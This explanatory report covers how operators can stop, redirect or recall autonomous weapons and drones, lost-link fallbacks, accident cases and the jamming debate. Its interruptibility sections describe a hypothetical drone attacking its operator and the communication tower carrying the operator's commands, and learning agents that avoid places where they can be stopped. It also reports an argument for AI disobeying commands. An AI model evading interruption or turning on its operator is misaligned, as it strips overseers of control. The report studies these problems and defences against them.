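The operator of a group can withdraw one task or change the goal of the whole group. Under central tasking, the operator withdraws a task by deleting it from one list and notifying one machine. In an auction, the operator has to cancel the task itself, and every machine that could bid for it has to receive the cancellation. If the operator only orders drone A to leave the north bridge, the group may treat the task there as unfinished and award it to drone B.

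Changing the goal is often more practical, since one person cannot steer dozens of machines individually. Hepworth and colleagues argue that people should increasingly command such machines rather than control each movement. They borrow from mission command, in which officers explain what they want to achieve and let subordinates work out how. The commander sets the intent, roles, rules and constraints, then monitors progress. For a group of search drones, this could mean specifying the object to look for, the boundary of the area, the time to stop and the actions that need approval. To take back control, the commander changes one of these and lets the machines reorganize themselves.

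Mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order as well as its wording. A lieutenant sent to search a valley for launchers will probably also report a column of refugees, even if the order didn't mention them, whereas a group of drones will report them only if its instructions include them. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem, answering "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. They illustrate their proposal with a fictional scenario, so it still needs trials with real groups of machines. Until machines can infer the purpose of an order, their constraints have to spell out much of what an officer would leave unsaid.

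A group that follows local rules is the hardest to redirect, because the group's goal is not stored in any machine. The operator has to change the rules in every machine, and the effect on the group may be as difficult to predict as the original behaviour. With any method, some machines will receive a new goal before others. Until all of them have it, some may still search an area that the rest have left, or treat as a target something the operator has just ruled out. Operators can manage this if each machine reports which order it is following, so that they know, for example, that 27 of 30 drones have accepted the change and three are still acting on the old goal.

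## The ways an operator can step in

An operator can refuse a recommendation by doing nothing, but has to send a command to stop a drone that has begun its dive. The command has to suit the function and the moment. There are six main kinds of intervention: consent, veto, abort, override, takeover and deactivation. They differ in what the operator must do, what happens if the operator does nothing, how late they still work, and what condition they leave the machine in. A machine's *safe state* is the condition it is meant to settle into when someone stops it.

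Official documents use these words loosely. The Department of Defense refers to operators who can "override operation" of an autonomous weapon, which could mean anything from cancelling one attack to switching the weapon off. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), counts taking manual control as a form of override. A manufacturer could therefore meet a requirement for "an override" with any of several controls, including some that would be useless in the emergency the buyer had in mind.

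### Before the machine acts

*Consent* means that the machine waits until a person approves an action. If the operator does nothing, the weapon stays locked, which is its safe state. An operator who wants to stop an action after approving it needs a different control.

Consent is weaker when approval becomes a formality. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which is trust in how the system performs. An operator who approves everything formally has direct control but in practice relies on trust in the system.

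With a *veto*, the machine announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless a person forbids it, so an operator who does nothing permits the action. After a veto, the machine goes back to waiting or searching. Designers have to decide how long a veto lasts, because a system that reassesses its radar picture every second may propose the same aircraft as a target again a moment later.

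A veto works only until the countdown ends. Puscas writes that Patriot crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution in 2003, when the system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, so the crews also had to work out in that time that the screen was misleading them.

Neither default is always safer. If a drone is about to attack a lorry, waiting for an operator's consent protects anyone standing nearby, but if a missile is about to hit a ship, waiting may get the crew killed.

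### Breaking off an attack

An *abort* stops an action that has already begun. If the operator sends no command, the machine completes the action. A machine usually can't stop and wait mid-action, so its safe state has to be another manoeuvre. An aircraft that aborts a landing climbs away, and a munition that aborts a dive pulls up and circles. An abort works as long as the command can still reach the machine and the machine has room to turn.

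The Switchblade, a family of American loitering munitions that soldiers launch from tubes, has such a control, called a wave-off. The manufacturer says in its announcement, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020), that operators of the Switchblade 600 can abort "at any time" if they see non-combatants near the target, then attack the same target or choose another. The munition can travel 50 miles to an area and circle several times while the operator confirms the target, so the operator may have a fair amount of time to abort. Seapower, a naval magazine, also describes the wave-off but appears to rely on the company. The manufacturer kept the feature in the newer models it announced in *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (ASDNews, 2025).

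The claim that an operator can wave off a munition "at any time" cannot be literally true. If a child runs into view when a munition diving at 50 metres per second is 100 metres from its target, there are two seconds until impact. If the operator takes one second to react and the command takes half a second to arrive, the munition has 25 metres left to turn away. Neither announcement gives the last moment when a wave-off works, although a unit would need to know it when planning an attack near civilians. After a wave-off, the munition is still in the air with its explosive and a limited battery, so the operator has to find it another target or a place to come down harmlessly.

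An operator watching video from an Israeli Harop can also break off its attack and send it back to searching. This control is of little use in the Harop's fully autonomous mode, which doesn't require anyone to watch.

### Changing a decision in flight

In an *override*, an operator replaces one of the machine's decisions while the machine keeps running. The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile with a two-way satellite link, allows this. After launch, an operator can send it to an alternative target stored in its memory or to new coordinates, and the missile flies there by itself. If nobody intervenes, it continues to the original target.

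The machine keeps running during an override, so the override's safety depends on the new instruction. To be able to cancel a strike by redirecting the missile, planners need to choose a harmless destination beforehand, such as a stretch of empty sea. Redirection works only while the missile has a link and enough fuel to reach the destination, so fewer destinations are possible as the flight goes on.

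An override requires more knowledge than an abort. To abort an attack, the operator only has to know that it is wrong, but redirecting the missile also requires knowing that the new target is right. The new target needs the same legal and intelligence checks as the old one. Researchers have used Tomahawk supervision to study how many missiles one person can manage.

### Taking over and switching off

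In a *takeover*, a person starts performing the function in place of the machine. If the person does nothing, the machine carries on. A takeover has no built-in safe state, because safety then depends on the person, who may have been looking at something else a moment before. It works only if the machine has manual controls and the person has enough time to understand the situation.

Some machines have no manual flight controls. Puscas cites studies of reconnaissance drones whose operators wanted to "fly the camera", meaning to point it where they needed without controlling the aircraft. Designers therefore concentrated on interfaces without direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. This suits the job, but the operator can only redirect the drone, not fly it by hand.

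Handing a function back can cause accidents. Puscas cites early studies of automated cars that found the boundary between partial and high automation particularly dangerous. Drivers crashed when they believed the car was doing more of the driving than it was.

*Deactivation* means switching off a function, or the whole system, that would otherwise keep running. An operator can do this at almost any time, but it affects only what the machine has not yet done. For example, crews of the Phalanx naval gun have a hold-fire control that prevents it from firing. Holding fire is safe for a friendly aircraft nearby but not for a ship under attack.

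Disengaging an autopilot combines deactivation and takeover. The pilot presses a button to switch off the automatic function and takes hold of the controls. If the pilot only presses the button, nobody is flying the aircraft.

### Stopping one function or the whole system

The Phalanx crew can use the hold-fire control to stop the gun from firing while the radar goes on tracking. Patriot and Aegis air defences have a similar option, which lets the crew take back the decision to fire but keep the automatic tracking. Work (2021) notes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that both can revert quickly from automatic operation to human control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the area. Department of Defense policy requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating "system functions", not just an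 off switch for the whole weapon.

Switching off an entire aircraft in flight is dangerous because it still has height, speed and perhaps explosives on board. An emergency stop button works well on a factory robot because the robot is bolted to the floor. A four-rotor drone falls as soon as its rotors stop. A fixed-wing drone can glide for a while, but without working flight controls nobody can control where it lands. Some fighters, including the F-16, are unstable by design and need constant computer corrections to stay in the air. The safe state for an aircraft is therefore controlled flight with its weapons locked, followed by a landing.

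Even stopping a single function can have side effects. Suppose a drone uses the same camera software to recognise vehicles and to find its position when an enemy jams satellite signals. An operator who switches off the software to stop an attack may also leave the drone unable to navigate. Designers can avoid this by giving the attack function its own switch, but only if they notice in time that the two functions share software.

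The table shows what each intervention could look like in four kinds of function.

| Intervention | Movement | Targeting | Recommendation | Group coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The drone keeps circling until the operator approves a new route | The weapon stays locked until the operator approves the attack | Nothing happens until a commander approves the proposal | The machines keep their old tasks until the operator approves new ones |
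| Veto | The drone takes a detour unless the operator forbids it in time | The weapon fires after a countdown unless the crew forbids it | The software forwards a nomination unless an analyst blocks it in time | The machines start the tasks they have won unless the operator forbids it in time |
| Abort | The aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs | The munition breaks off its dive and circles | The commander withdraws an approved request before anyone fires | The operator cancels a task for every machine that could take it on |
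| Override | The operator moves a waypoint | The operator selects another target | The commander chooses another option, or an analyst corrects a label | The operator changes the boundary of the search |
| Takeover | A pilot flies by hand | A gunner aims and fires by hand | Staff do the analysis themselves | The operator gives each machine its task |
| Deactivation | The operator switches off route planning, and the drone holds a fixed pattern | The crew switches off automatic fire, and tracking continues | The staff switch off the recommendations and keep the map | The operator stops the exchange of tasks, and each machine holds its position |

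Takeover becomes less practical from left to right, since one person can fly an aircraft by hand but cannot steer 30 drones at once. Veto is riskier for recommendations than it looks, because a nomination that nobody blocked may reach the commander looking as though an analyst had endorsed it.

### Why stopping a launcher recalls nothing

A stop command affects only the machine that receives it. When a crew halts a launcher, it fires no more missiles, but those already in the air keep going unless they have their own receiver and a programmed response to the command. If a launcher fires every four seconds and each missile flies for 20 seconds, up to five missiles may be in the air when the crew halts it. Naval gun shells have no receiver, so nobody can recall them.

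The point of no return therefore depends on the weapon. A shell reaches it when fired. A missile without a data link reaches it at launch, even if it flies for many minutes and selects its target at the end. A munition with a link reaches it when it no longer has room to turn away, or earlier if the link fails.

Some weapons have two such points. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that guides itself to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small submunitions called skeets. Within seconds of release, each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle. Work calculates that keeping a person in the loop for each skeet would require 40 operators, and he concludes that human supervision of every step is impractical. He adds that requiring it could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which might do more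 harm to civilians.

Work's example is convincing for the final seconds, but less so for the time before them. One operator could stop all 40 skeets by keeping the dispenser closed, if the dispenser had a receiver. Work accepts that designers can include points where a person reviews the system and decides whether to stop, continue or change the plan, where this is feasible and valuable. His opponents want the ability to deactivate a weapon at any step. Both sides could agree on a control at any step that lasts long enough for a person to use it, though they would still have to argue about cost.

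The drawbacks of a data link can decide whether a weapon is fielded. In the 1990s the United States began developing LOCAAS, a small munition that could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Its tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially when the weapon searched larger areas or flew longer. Work writes that a data link could have solved the problem but would have made the weapon more expensive and given an enemy something new to attack.

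### What an intervention needs

To stop a machine, an operator needs a working stop button, a display that shows what the machine is doing, a path for the command, the authority to give it, and a machine that carries it out. Puscas describes similar requirements using three terms from robotics research: *observability* (the operator can monitor the machine's status), *predictability* (the operator understands how it behaves), and *directability* (the operator can influence it). A munition that sends video but cannot receive commands is observable but not directable, so its operator cannot intervene when the video shows a mistake.

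Operators intervene to prevent something, so the display has to help them judge what will happen next. Puscas describes a common three-level model of situation awareness, in which the operator perceives an object, understands what it means, and projects what it will do next. With an approaching aircraft, the operator sees a symbol on the screen, recognises an airliner on its normal route, and expects it to pass overhead. An operator who only sees the symbol has little reason to intervene.

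Puscas blames an overly complex display for the USS Vincennes crew's mistake about the Iranian airliner, while Work blames the mental overload of commanders facing aircraft and gunboats at the same time. These explanations are compatible, since a bad display does the most harm when people have no time to work out what it shows.

Department of Defense policy requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that clearly shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status. Puscas collects further proposals, including signals that show the current mode and the limits within which the automation works, and support for returning to manual control. She warns against confusing "clear" with "simple", because many experts think a tidy screen merely hides a system's complexity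 from its users. That complexity may then surface in an emergency.

Some researchers want the machine to prompt the operator for help. In one approach that Puscas describes, the system would send the operator a message such as "I need input" or "I do not know". This would help only when the software can detect its own uncertainty, so it would not catch an error made with a high confidence score, such as a program labelling a school bus a troop carrier with a score of 99 per cent.

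The command then has to travel from the operator's screen through software, a radio and a receiver to the part of the machine that acts on it. If anything along this path fails, so does the intervention. The operator also needs confirmation that the command has arrived, because otherwise they can't tell a successful abort from a lost one until it is too late to try anything else.

Authority to step in depends on both the system's design and the chain of command. In *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, an Australian defence review, Pilling (2015) distinguishes *adjustable autonomy*, in which a person decides which tasks to delegate, from *adaptive autonomy*, in which the computer has exclusive control and allocates tasks to the operator. Under adaptive autonomy, an operator cannot take back a task unless the computer hands it over. Within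 the chain of command, the soldier who sees children near the target may not be the one holding the controls, and asking headquarters for permission may take longer than the munition's flight. A unit can reduce this problem by giving many people the authority to stop an attack, even though only a few can start one.

Strict obedience is not always desirable. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that civilian AI systems should sometimes refuse unsafe commands, as a guide dog refuses to lead its handler into traffic. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighters out of dives, already acts against a disoriented pilot's inputs for a few seconds.

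For weapons, this argument mainly justifies refusing orders to fire, not orders to stop. Software can save lives by refusing to fire at a hospital, but if it refuses to stop firing, operators lose the last check on its mistakes. Refusing to stop is easier to justify for movement, because a drone over a town should probably ignore an order to cut its engines. One of Mirsky's examples is a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. A weapon that left its assigned area for an equally good reason would break one of the limits that made it acceptable to launch.

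### The drone that never attacked its operator

In 2023, a story spread about a simulation that never took place, in which an AI-controlled US Air Force drone turned on its operator. The story came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. The society's summary, which Willison (2023) quotes, presented it as a simulated test. In the story, the drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a person had the final say on each attack. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who kept saying no. According to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, Hamilton added that the drone then lost points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's commands.

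The society added a correction on 2 June. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment". He still considered the outcome plausible.

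The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves. The reasoning in it still deserves attention because researchers had already studied the underlying problem mathematically.

### Safe interruptibility

The problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more numerical reward. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it in. Ignoring travel time, outdoor work earns an average of 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person wanted to keep the robot dry but has taught it to avoid the more important job.

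A second example shows how software can come to avoid being interrupted. In one place, it can earn 0.9 points per step, and nobody interrupts it. It can also move to another place and earn 1 point per step, but there an operator may force it to go back, which earns 0 points. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before, so without interruptions, moving is worth 2 points in total and staying is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Software that takes the interruptions into account will therefore stay where nobody can interrupt it.

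This software chooses the option with the higher score, without attacking anyone or disabling a button. A drone trained in a similar way might learn to take routes with poor radio reception, and its operators could easily mistake the weak connection for bad luck.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training do not change what it eventually learns. It should come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They achieve this partly by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the system's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. The operator's signal makes the software follow different instructions for a while, such as an instruction to step back from a cliff.

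Whether this works depends on how the software learns. Suppose a move leads to a position where the best next action is worth 10 points, but half the time the operator forces an action worth nothing. A method called Q-learning rates the move by the best next action available, so its estimate stays at 10. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action actually taken, so its estimate falls towards 5 and the move becomes less attractive. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

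The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from any other, and requires the software to try every action in every situation infinitely often. The guarantee holds only in the long run. The button must also be made to fail sometimes during training, because software that an operator always stops in the same place never learns what would happen after that point. Under one schedule that fits the proof, the button would work 90 per cent of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99 per cent after 10,000. Deliberate failures may be acceptable in a simulator, but nobody should accept them in a live weapon.

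Safe interruptibility also has the drawback that the software learns nothing from being stopped. If an operator keeps aborting attacks on a road because it runs past a school, the software will go on treating the road as a good place to attack. Someone has to build the operator's reason into the system another way, such as by changing the rewards or banning attacks in the area. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already specified the rewards correctly, which is a large assumption for a weapon.

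Earlier work assumed that the software perceives its surroundings perfectly. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) show that when an adversary can create dangerous situations, as enemies in war often can, designers have to trade off the software's chance of learning the best behaviour against its chance of escaping the danger.

These results matter little for most of the weapons described so far. A homing program with fixed settings does not learn during flight, so it can't learn to evade a wave-off. They matter more for software that learns whole missions by trial and error, particularly if its training includes operators who interrupt it. Developers can test whether such software has learned to avoid being stopped by comparing its behaviour in areas with good and bad reception, or with the stop control switched on and off.

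### A stop path outside the learned software

Engineers can also route the stop command around the learned software. In an armed drone, for example, a separate receiver could cut power to the weapon release, whatever the main computer commands. The learned software then cannot block, delay or misinterpret the stop command, and engineers can test the stop circuit without understanding the software.

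A separate circuit works best for weapon release, because cutting power leaves the weapon locked. For movement, the drone also needs a backup controller, as in run-time assurance, to keep it in the air and land it safely.

The separate path does not remove the incentive in Orseau and Armstrong's example. The software cannot interfere with the circuit, but it can still learn to avoid the places where the signal gets through. It may also produce the picture the operator relies on. If it labels a bus as a tank, the operator has no reason to press the stop button, even if the button is perfectly reliable.

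An enemy who can imitate the stop signal can disarm the drone, so designers have to make the receiver check that each command is genuine. If the check is too strict, the receiver may reject a real command that arrives garbled.

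## Limits and fallback behaviour when the operator cannot be reached

An operator cannot stop a machine that cannot receive commands. Jamming, a hill or a broken antenna can cut the link, and some weapons never have one. Without a link, people control the machine only through decisions they made earlier. They may have limited what it can attack, where and for how long. They may also have given it a fallback behaviour, which is what it does when it loses contact or meets a condition it cannot handle.

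### Limits set before launch

A limit on the type of target works best in a place where nothing else resembles that target. Work cites CAPTOR, a mine the US Navy introduced in 1979. It was meant to sit anchored in deep water, ignore surface ships and release a homing torpedo when it heard a hostile submarine. Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low, because there was nothing civilian at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

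Limits on area and duration depend on each other when the target moves. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s, which the Navy never used in combat, flew towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it searched the whole area that the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. In half an hour, a ship with a top speed of 30 knots can reach any point within 15 nautical miles, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle is four times as large and more likely to contain somebody else's ship.

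Fuel alone is a poor substitute for a time limit. LOCAAS, a small search munition that the Pentagon tested but never fielded, could search a larger area when its target was closer, because it arrived with more fuel left.

A cap on the number of attacks matters for machines that can fire more than once. If a drone with four missiles mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, a cap of one attack per approval prevents it from repeating the mistake with its other three missiles, though not from hitting the first bus.

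Each limit is only as reliable as the machine's ability to measure what it limits. A munition that receives false satellite signals may leave its permitted area while its computer still calculates that it is inside. A limit on target type depends on recognition software, which can misidentify targets. A time limit needs only an onboard clock, so it is a useful backup when the other limits fail.

### What a machine can do without orders

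Designers can choose among six basic fallbacks:

- *Continuing* with the task avoids wasting the mission, but the machine also continues with any mistake.
- *Circling* gives the crew time to restore the link, though it uses fuel and may keep the aircraft inside the jammed area.
- *Returning* saves the aircraft if it has enough fuel and can still navigate. An enemy may follow it back to its crew.
- *Landing* ends the flight soon, possibly on unsuitable ground or in enemy hands.
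- *Disarming* locks the weapon or makes the warhead safe, but the machine still has to go somewhere.
- *Self-destructing* stops a machine from flying on or falling into enemy hands, at the risk of hurting whoever is below.

Movement and weapon release are separate functions, so one machine can combine two fallbacks. It can disarm and return, for example.

When a surveillance aircraft loses contact with its operator, it is usually best for it to circle for a few minutes and then return. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) describes lost contact as routine, with crews almost always regaining control soon afterwards. The main danger is a collision, so other pilots need to know what the aircraft will do.

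It is less clear how long the drone should wait before turning back. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively had 12 retired air traffic controllers manage a simulated busy sector near Los Angeles with one drone in it. When the drone lost its link, it turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or continued on its planned route. The choice of procedure made no statistically significant difference to how often aircraft came too close together or to the controllers' workload, though 12 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The result offers some reassurance about drones that behave predictably, but it doesn't cover drones that deviate from their procedure, because the simulated drone always followed its own.

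An armed drone can fly the same way, but it should also lock its weapons when the link fails, because nobody can withdraw an earlier approval. Locked weapons still contain explosives, so the drone's route home should avoid towns in case it crashes. In April 2009, a Predator drone carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact and crashed without returning to its base (U.S. Air Force, 2009).

A munition in its final dive has no time to circle or return. It can pull up if it still has room, but otherwise it can only continue, disarm or destroy itself. Continuing is easier to defend for a munition than for the other two machines, because an operator may have approved the target two seconds earlier. Small attack drones also often lose their signal in a steep dive even without jamming, so breaking off at every lost signal would abandon many attacks that the operator wanted to finish. But if the link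 fails two minutes before impact, people may have walked up to the target since the operator last saw it. Designers could therefore let the munition continue only if the operator's last confirmation is no more than a few seconds old, and make it break off or disarm otherwise.

### A typical lost-link sequence

A drone's link has two halves. The uplink carries commands to the aircraft, while the downlink carries video and flight data back to the crew. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) counts the failure of either half as a lost link. For a large drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, the sequence usually runs as follows:

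1. The crew stores an emergency route on the aircraft, with points to fly to and an altitude for each, and updates it during the mission.
2. The link fails. If the aircraft loses only its downlink, it still obeys commands, but the crew can't see what it is doing. Reaper crews then switch off the uplink on purpose, because this aircraft starts its emergency route only when the uplink is gone.
3. The aircraft may continue as before for a set time, in case the link returns.
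4. On some aircraft, the transponder automatically sends the code 7400, which tells air traffic controllers that the pilot has lost control.
5. The aircraft follows its emergency route to a point where it can circle, while the crew tries other antennas or another control station.
6. If the crew restores the link, it takes over again. If recovery is not feasible, the aircraft goes to a termination point, a place that planners chose beforehand for ending the flight.

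The fallback also changes with the phase of flight. An aircraft speeding down a runway can't start circling, so the Reaper has separate software rules for losing its link at high speed on the ground. It can continue a take-off without the pilot. This contributed to an accident on 13 June 2021, described by AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command. A Reaper that was pulling to the left lost its downlink during take-off, nobody corrected the turn, and it ran off the runway.

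### The Reaper that followed an old plan

The emergency route is useful only if the aircraft has the right one stored. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* describes a Reaper that crashed on 6 May 2017 because it had an old route stored. One crew had flown it by satellite during the mission, then handed it over near the airfield to a second crew using a direct radio link. The second pilot tried to send a new emergency route and saw the message "Emergency Mission Transmitting", but the aircraft never received the route.

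About 22 minutes after the handover, another Reaper on the ground drowned out the downlink. The crew followed procedure and switched off the uplink, expecting the aircraft to fly the new route. Instead, it climbed and flew away from the airfield on the first crew's route. That crew hadn't deleted the points the aircraft had already passed, so the route led far back into the mission area. The first part of the route also switched off the transmitters the second crew needed to regain contact. The satellite crew couldn't help because the second crew had shut down the satellite modem to save time later, a common practice. The Reaper ran out of fuel two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed. The aircraft had cost more than $10 million, but nobody was hurt.

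The manufacturer found no malfunction in the aircraft. Its fallback worked but followed the wrong instructions. The pilot's message confirmed only that the control station was transmitting. A reply from the aircraft stating which route it had stored could have exposed the error 20 minutes before it mattered.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact with its operators about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), its software should have sent it back to base. Instead, it flew about 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around the capital. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the helicopter was about 40 miles from Washington and that the loss of contact lasted about 20 minutes.

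Admiral James Winnefeld, who was responsible for defending North American airspace, watched from an operations centre. In CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down*, he later said the options were to let the unmanned helicopter fly over the capital region, let it run out of fuel and hope it hit a field, or shoot it down, preferably not over a populated area. Fighters were about to take off when the operators regained control from a second ground station and landed the helicopter safely.

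The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedure. The Register, citing Aviation Week, adds that a command apparently arrived just as the helicopter was about to start its lost-link routine and made it abandon that routine. If so, the brief contact caused more trouble than a continuous loss of link would have. Tests that only cut the link cleanly would have missed this fault, so testers also need to break the link for a second, restore it and break it again.

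The Navy pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident, though that is a short record for such a rare event. The Navy also imposed flight restrictions and changed the software.

### The Reaper over Afghanistan

On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone on a combat mission in Afghanistan. When the drone stayed on a course that would take it out of the country, a crewed American aircraft "took proactive measures to down" it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The Reaper hit a mountainside in the north, and the Air Force received no reports of civilian injuries.

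Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives more detail, citing a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents. In this account, the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan, and repeated attempts to regain control had failed. An F-15E fighter disabled the drone by hitting its engine with a missile. The controller then regained contact at the last minute and deliberately steered it into the mountain.

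The Register reports that this Reaper had also failed to follow its safety procedure, but does not explain why. Two famous cases are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, but they do show that a fallback needs a backup that doesn't rely on the same software. In this case the backup was a crewed fighter, which a small front-line unit will not have for each of its drones.

### The argument from jamming

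Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that jamming leaves armies no choice. The argument has four premises:

1. An enemy can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator.
2. Without the link, the drone can finish its attack only if its own software takes over.
3. No other connection can replace the radio.
4. Giving up the attack would cost too much.

It follows, on this view, that armies need drones that can attack by themselves.

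The war in Ukraine strongly supports the first premise, since jamming there is common enough that manufacturers sell guidance software to overcome it. CSIS credits this software with extra hits, but some of them probably came from steadier steering, so not all of the improvement is due to overcoming jamming.

Jamming can cut the link to the operator, but this doesn't mean the software has to take over every function. Terminal guidance only follows an object that a person has already marked, and in attacks on fixed sites, such as Operation Spiderweb, people choose the site before launch. Jamming is a good reason to automate navigation and tracking in all these cases, but it is a reason to automate target selection only when the target moves and the link fails before anyone has seen the target.

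Ukraine's long-range hunts for lorries on Russian supply roads come closest to that case. Yet the Azov unit lets only an operator decide to attack, a rule that would be pointless if drones at that distance never had a working link. Jamming is therefore probably often patchy, and a drone could search by itself and request approval once it has a usable connection.

### Fibre-optic drones

The third premise fails at short range. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable that carries video and commands as light, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. Both armies in Ukraine used such drones widely in 2025. Russian crews flew them against the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. The operator normally has a clear picture until impact and can break off the attack as long as the drone has room to turn.

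The cable's spool takes up weight that could otherwise go to explosives or batteries. The cable can also snag on trees or break, and drones flying close together could tangle their cables. The main limit is range. Spools of 10 to 20 kilometres were typical in 2025, and although longer ones exist, a road 100 miles (about 160 kilometres) away is eight times the reach of a 20-kilometre cable. The operator also has to work within a cable's length of the target, or have someone else launch the drone from within that distance.

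Fibre-optic drones are therefore an exception to the claim that jamming always forces a choice between autonomy and failure. The claim still largely holds for long-range attacks on moving targets. Fibre-optic drones also need a fallback, because a broken cable cuts them off from the operator just as jamming cuts off a radio-controlled drone.

### Turning back as an alternative

Whether giving up is acceptable depends on the drone and the target. If every unsuccessful drone came home, a unit without terminal guidance would lose few extra drones, but at the hit rates CSIS reported, it would still have to fly about five times as often as a unit with guidance. A moving lorry would probably be gone before the second attempt.

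Many small attack drones can't return because they carry batteries for a one-way flight, and a crew has good reason not to want a live explosive landing beside it. The realistic alternative is to disarm and land somewhere empty. The unit then loses a cheap drone and misses the target, which is acceptable if the target is a single lorry in a village but perhaps not if it is a missile launcher about to fire.

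The fallback also gives the enemy some influence over the drone. The enemy can protect a target by placing a jammer next to it if drones always turn back when they lose contact. If they always attack instead, jamming removes the operator's last chance to stop a mistake. A commander can vary the fallback by location, for instance by letting drones continue over an empty stretch of front line and making them disarm near houses.

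Where all four premises hold, they show that an attack would fail without autonomous target selection. But the software may still be unable to tell a military lorry from a civilian one, and jamming does not make that distinction any easier.

### Advance control directives

Setting limits and fallbacks for each mission involves many judgements, and a commander who makes them in a hurry may leave gaps. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes recording these judgements in an *advance control directive*. Her chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, which has the same title as the work by Hepworth and colleagues, sets out the idea. She models it on the medical directive in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

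Devitt wants commanders to prepare the directive together with lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down events that are too fast for people to follow and speeding up those that are too slow to hold anyone's attention. An undersea surveillance mission of several weeks, for example, could become a series of decisions that a commander works through in an afternoon. The commander would then sign a document that covers, among other things:

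- what the machine can do and where it is vulnerable;
- the terrain, weather and types of mission it is approved for;
- the commander's goals and the risks the commander accepts;
- which behaviour the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does;
- what happens to a damaged machine, and which records it keeps for a later review.

During the mission, the machine would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the response the commander had authorised. When contact resumed, it would hand over its records. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in a given case, it should have a directive that explains why and makes someone answerable for it, but she doesn't endorse any particular weapon. A commander who received only selected facts, or who ticked a box without thinking, would not have given valid consent to what followed.

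Instructions given in advance can't cover everything. Suppose a directive allows a munition to attack an artillery battery in a wood if the link fails. Overnight, families fleeing a nearby village camp among the trees. The instructions don't mention them, and the commander who would have called off the attack can't reach the munition. A human subordinate would probably hesitate. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) found that autonomous vehicles of every kind then depended heavily on people to change a plan after an unexpected event. Software has improved a great deal since, but replanning a route around a storm is still much easier than recognising that an attack is no longer justified.

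Devitt herself writes that a wealth of evidence shows medical directives fail to produce the results that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and real cases are more complicated than the conversations that came before them. War is at least as unpredictable. A patient also decides about his or her own body, while a military directive puts at risk people who never signed it.

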